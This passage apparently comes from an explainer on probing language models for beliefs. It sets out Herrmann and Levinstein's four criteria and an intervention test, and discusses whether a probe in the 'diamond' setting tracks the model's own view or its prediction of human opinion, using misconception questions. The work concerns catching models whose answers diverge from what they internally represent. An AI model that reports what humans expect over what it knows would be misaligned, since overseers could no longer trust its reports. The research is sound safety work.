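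In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for saying that a model's internal activity represents a belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent across related statements and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it when producing answers. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the last requirement is met, but researchers can test it by altering the activity that the probe reads and seeing whether the model's answers change as they would if the belief had changed.

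These requirements don't guarantee that a probe will work for the diamond, because a model could use its prediction of human opinion as consistently as its own view of the facts. Questions about common misconceptions are a better test, because most people get them wrong but experts know the answers. If a probe's results match the experts' answers, it isn't tracking popular opinion, though it could still be tracking expert opinion. Researchers can't run this test on questions that experts can't answer, so to use the probe there, they have to assume that it still tracks what it tracked on questions with known answers.
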